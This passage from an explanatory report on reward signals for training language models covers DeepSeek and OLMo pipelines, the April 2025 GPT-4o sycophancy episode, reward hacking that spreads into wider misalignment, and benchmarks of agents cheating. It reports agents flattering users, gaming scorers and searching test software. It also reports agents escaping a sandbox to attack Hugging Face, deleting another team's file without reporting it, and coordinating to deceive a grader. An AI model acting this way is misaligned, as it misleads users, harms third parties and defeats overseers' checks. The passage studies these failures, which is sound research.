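| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The last stage hardly changed the results in mathematics and programming, which earlier stages had already trained heavily, but it raised scores by 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on Arena-Hard. The reward model is the most likely cause, though the stage also included more reasoning problems. Language models judge both conversation tests, and DeepSeek likewise prompts a language model to compare two answers for its reward model, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that language models rate highly.

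Even in mathematics, a reward for the final answer doesn't distinguish careful reasoning from a guess with invented reasoning if both end in the right answer, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

The developers of the Olmo models, who publish their training methods, divide the work in a similar way. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how they built the preference data for OLMo 2. They collected answers from OLMo 2 and 20 other models. GPT-4o took the place of the human raters used in RLHF and scored each answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the highest average score became the preferred one, and the developers chose the rejected one from the rest. They trained OLMo 2 on these pairs with DPO, then used reinforcement learning with a rule-based program in place of a learned reward model.

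*Olmo 3* (2025) describes training a model, after preference tuning, on about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with rewards from both programs and a language-model judge. The developers wanted the model to reason well on varied tasks without becoming less useful in general. They found that preference tuning worked best when they stopped it early, and they checked each version with informal chats as well as benchmarks.

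The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) notes that developers often fine-tune language models with verifiable rewards. The training recipes for R1 and Olmo 3 date from 2025, so developers may have trained the leading models of late 2026 differently.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

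OpenAI gave a fuller explanation a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

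An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without any fault in the primary signal. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the ratings have a weight of w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.3w and 0.6 + 0.9w. The flattering answer gets the higher total when w exceeds about 0.67, or 40% of the total weight.

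OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The same update also changed the use of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI does not report a test that removes one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the user ratings contributed. OpenAI also does not say what the primary signal was. If it was a reward model trained on human comparisons, then one kind of human feedback was limiting the effect of another. The episode is a warning about spontaneous user ratings, which differ from the judgements of raters who follow instructions.

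The checks before release also failed. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a weakness with the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no test that could block a release measured whether the model followed that rule.

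By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials go well.

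### Cheating that spreads beyond the check

When a flawed check rewards a shortcut, the agent may also learn to misbehave outside the task. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) links reward hacking in the company's own training environments to wider misbehaviour.

In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models showed clearly more misaligned behaviour once they had begun to hack their reward, while those that never learned to hack showed no such rise. The researchers then changed the training prompts to present hacking as compatible with good behaviour, a technique called inoculation prompting. Those models still hacked, but they scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. The wider misalignment therefore depended on both the hack and the context in which the model learned it.

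The same researchers tried to get this benefit without special prompts, by first training a model on synthetic documents describing hacking as acceptable. The model then expressed that belief, even under hostile questioning and in debate, but it still became misaligned when it learned to hack.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on shortcuts can learn a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator, whether or not it does the task. That would explain why a hack in one environment can lead to deception in another. The explanation would apply to learned rewards as much as to programmed ones, so a developer could not avoid the problem just by replacing one with the other.

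Agents have also cheated in tests without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the permitted scope of an evaluation. The institute used a language model to search records of the agents' reasoning and actions for cheating, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes agents that looked up solutions online, attacked systems outside the test and searched the test software for answers. The institute concluded that this behaviour depends substantially on training techniques and not on capability alone.

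Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a much larger case from July 2026. During a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, OpenAI agents escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. This happened during a test, not training, so the incident does not show which training reward, if any, had encouraged such behaviour.

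### Why Gray Swan's rates do not identify a cause

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lets readers compare many released models. For its reward-hacking benchmark, the company gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

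The benchmark covers 20 models. These are some of the results, including figures that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
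| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. For example, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be due to chance.

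The gap cannot show whether programs or learned rewards lead to more cheating, because the models also differ in size, training data and safety training, and a developer may combine several rewards in one model. Rates among Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A low rate could come from better verifiers, training that penalises cheating directly, or greater skill at solving the task honestly. Skill may matter a great deal, since the full-size GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than its smallest version on Helff and colleagues' train puzzles.

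The benchmark also uses "reward hacking" more broadly than training experiments do. An agent that deletes another team's file may have ignored an implicit limit in its instructions without raising any score. A robot similarly ignores an implicit limit when it breaks a decoration that its reward doesn't cover.

It is even harder to work out causes or failure rates from user reports. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 328 of them as sycophancy, 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests (some have more than one label). It rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the collection doesn't include the number of times agents worked as intended. It shows which failures people notice and choose to post about on sites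 such as GitHub and Hacker News.

### Symbolic rules outside language models

DeepSeek's answer checkers are neurosymbolic only in the wide sense and are used only during training, whereas a shield in the strict sense has to run for as long as the robot moves. DeepSeek also puts a separate safeguard, which Guo and colleagues call a risk control system, around the finished R1. They rate the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and find it much better with the safeguard. The system uses a written prompt to review risks at run time, but it cannot offer a shield's guarantees because it has no formal model of what could happen next.

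In robotics, vehicles, power and industry, a reward machine or shield would count as deployed if an organisation relied on it in daily operation. The robot that learned to place toast was a demonstration of one task, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues and Alinejad and colleagues tested their methods only in simulation. Such experiments can show that a method works under the conditions its designers chose, but not how well it would work after years of sensor wear, under changing safety rules, or with staff who did not write the formulas. They also cannot show whether companies already use such methods in their own plants or vehicles.

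### What the rewards cost to run

How much time people spend labelling depends on the system's design. Tuning the grader for Rule Based Rewards took only a few hundred labelled answers, whereas the reward model of Ouyang and colleagues took tens of thousands of ranked prompts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without human examples of reasoning, and Guo and colleagues conclude that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing matter more for reasoning than large-scale human annotation. Thumbs-up ratings are easy to collect because they come from people who are already using the product, but after the GPT-4o update OpenAI had to add tests to find out what behaviour the ratings had encouraged.

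Rules need upkeep, even when a program applies them. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics reject correct answers written in unexpected formats. Someone then has to extend the checker, for instance to accept 0.5 as well as 1/2. A language model checker can handle more formats, but policies learn to exploit its mistakes during training.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) is a practitioner's account of projects that used one or a few graphics processors (GPUs). In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The reward for a search agent, which credited other qualities only in combination with correctness, needed debugging over five versions of the agent. These are one person's experiences with small models, but they show that a verifiable reward with several parts can need repeated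 redesign.

A program isn't always faster than a reward model at grading answers. DeepSeek's supplement describes rule-based checks that need no GPU memory but often take a long time, because they may have to run code the model has written. DeepSeek reduces the delay by running the checks while the GPUs do other work. A reward model has to be loaded into GPU memory, process every answer, and then be moved out to make room for the next stage. Which method uses fewer resources therefore depends on how long the tests run and how large the reward model is.

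Exact checks can also waste computing on answers that teach the model nothing. DeepSeek's training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the advantages are 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal. For a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, all the answers are wrong in 43% of groups of eight; at 1%, they are all wrong in 92%. A learned reward usually gives different scores even to wrong answers, so it still provides a signal, though not necessarily a correct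 one.

When a developer changes its policy on how a model should behave, a system trained on human labels may need new judgements, because the old ones reflect the old policy. If the system uses written rules, the developer can edit them and have the grader score the answers again. Either way, the model usually needs more training before its behaviour changes. When OpenAI had to act within hours in April 2025, it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and then returned to a model it had already trained, without changing the reward or the labels.
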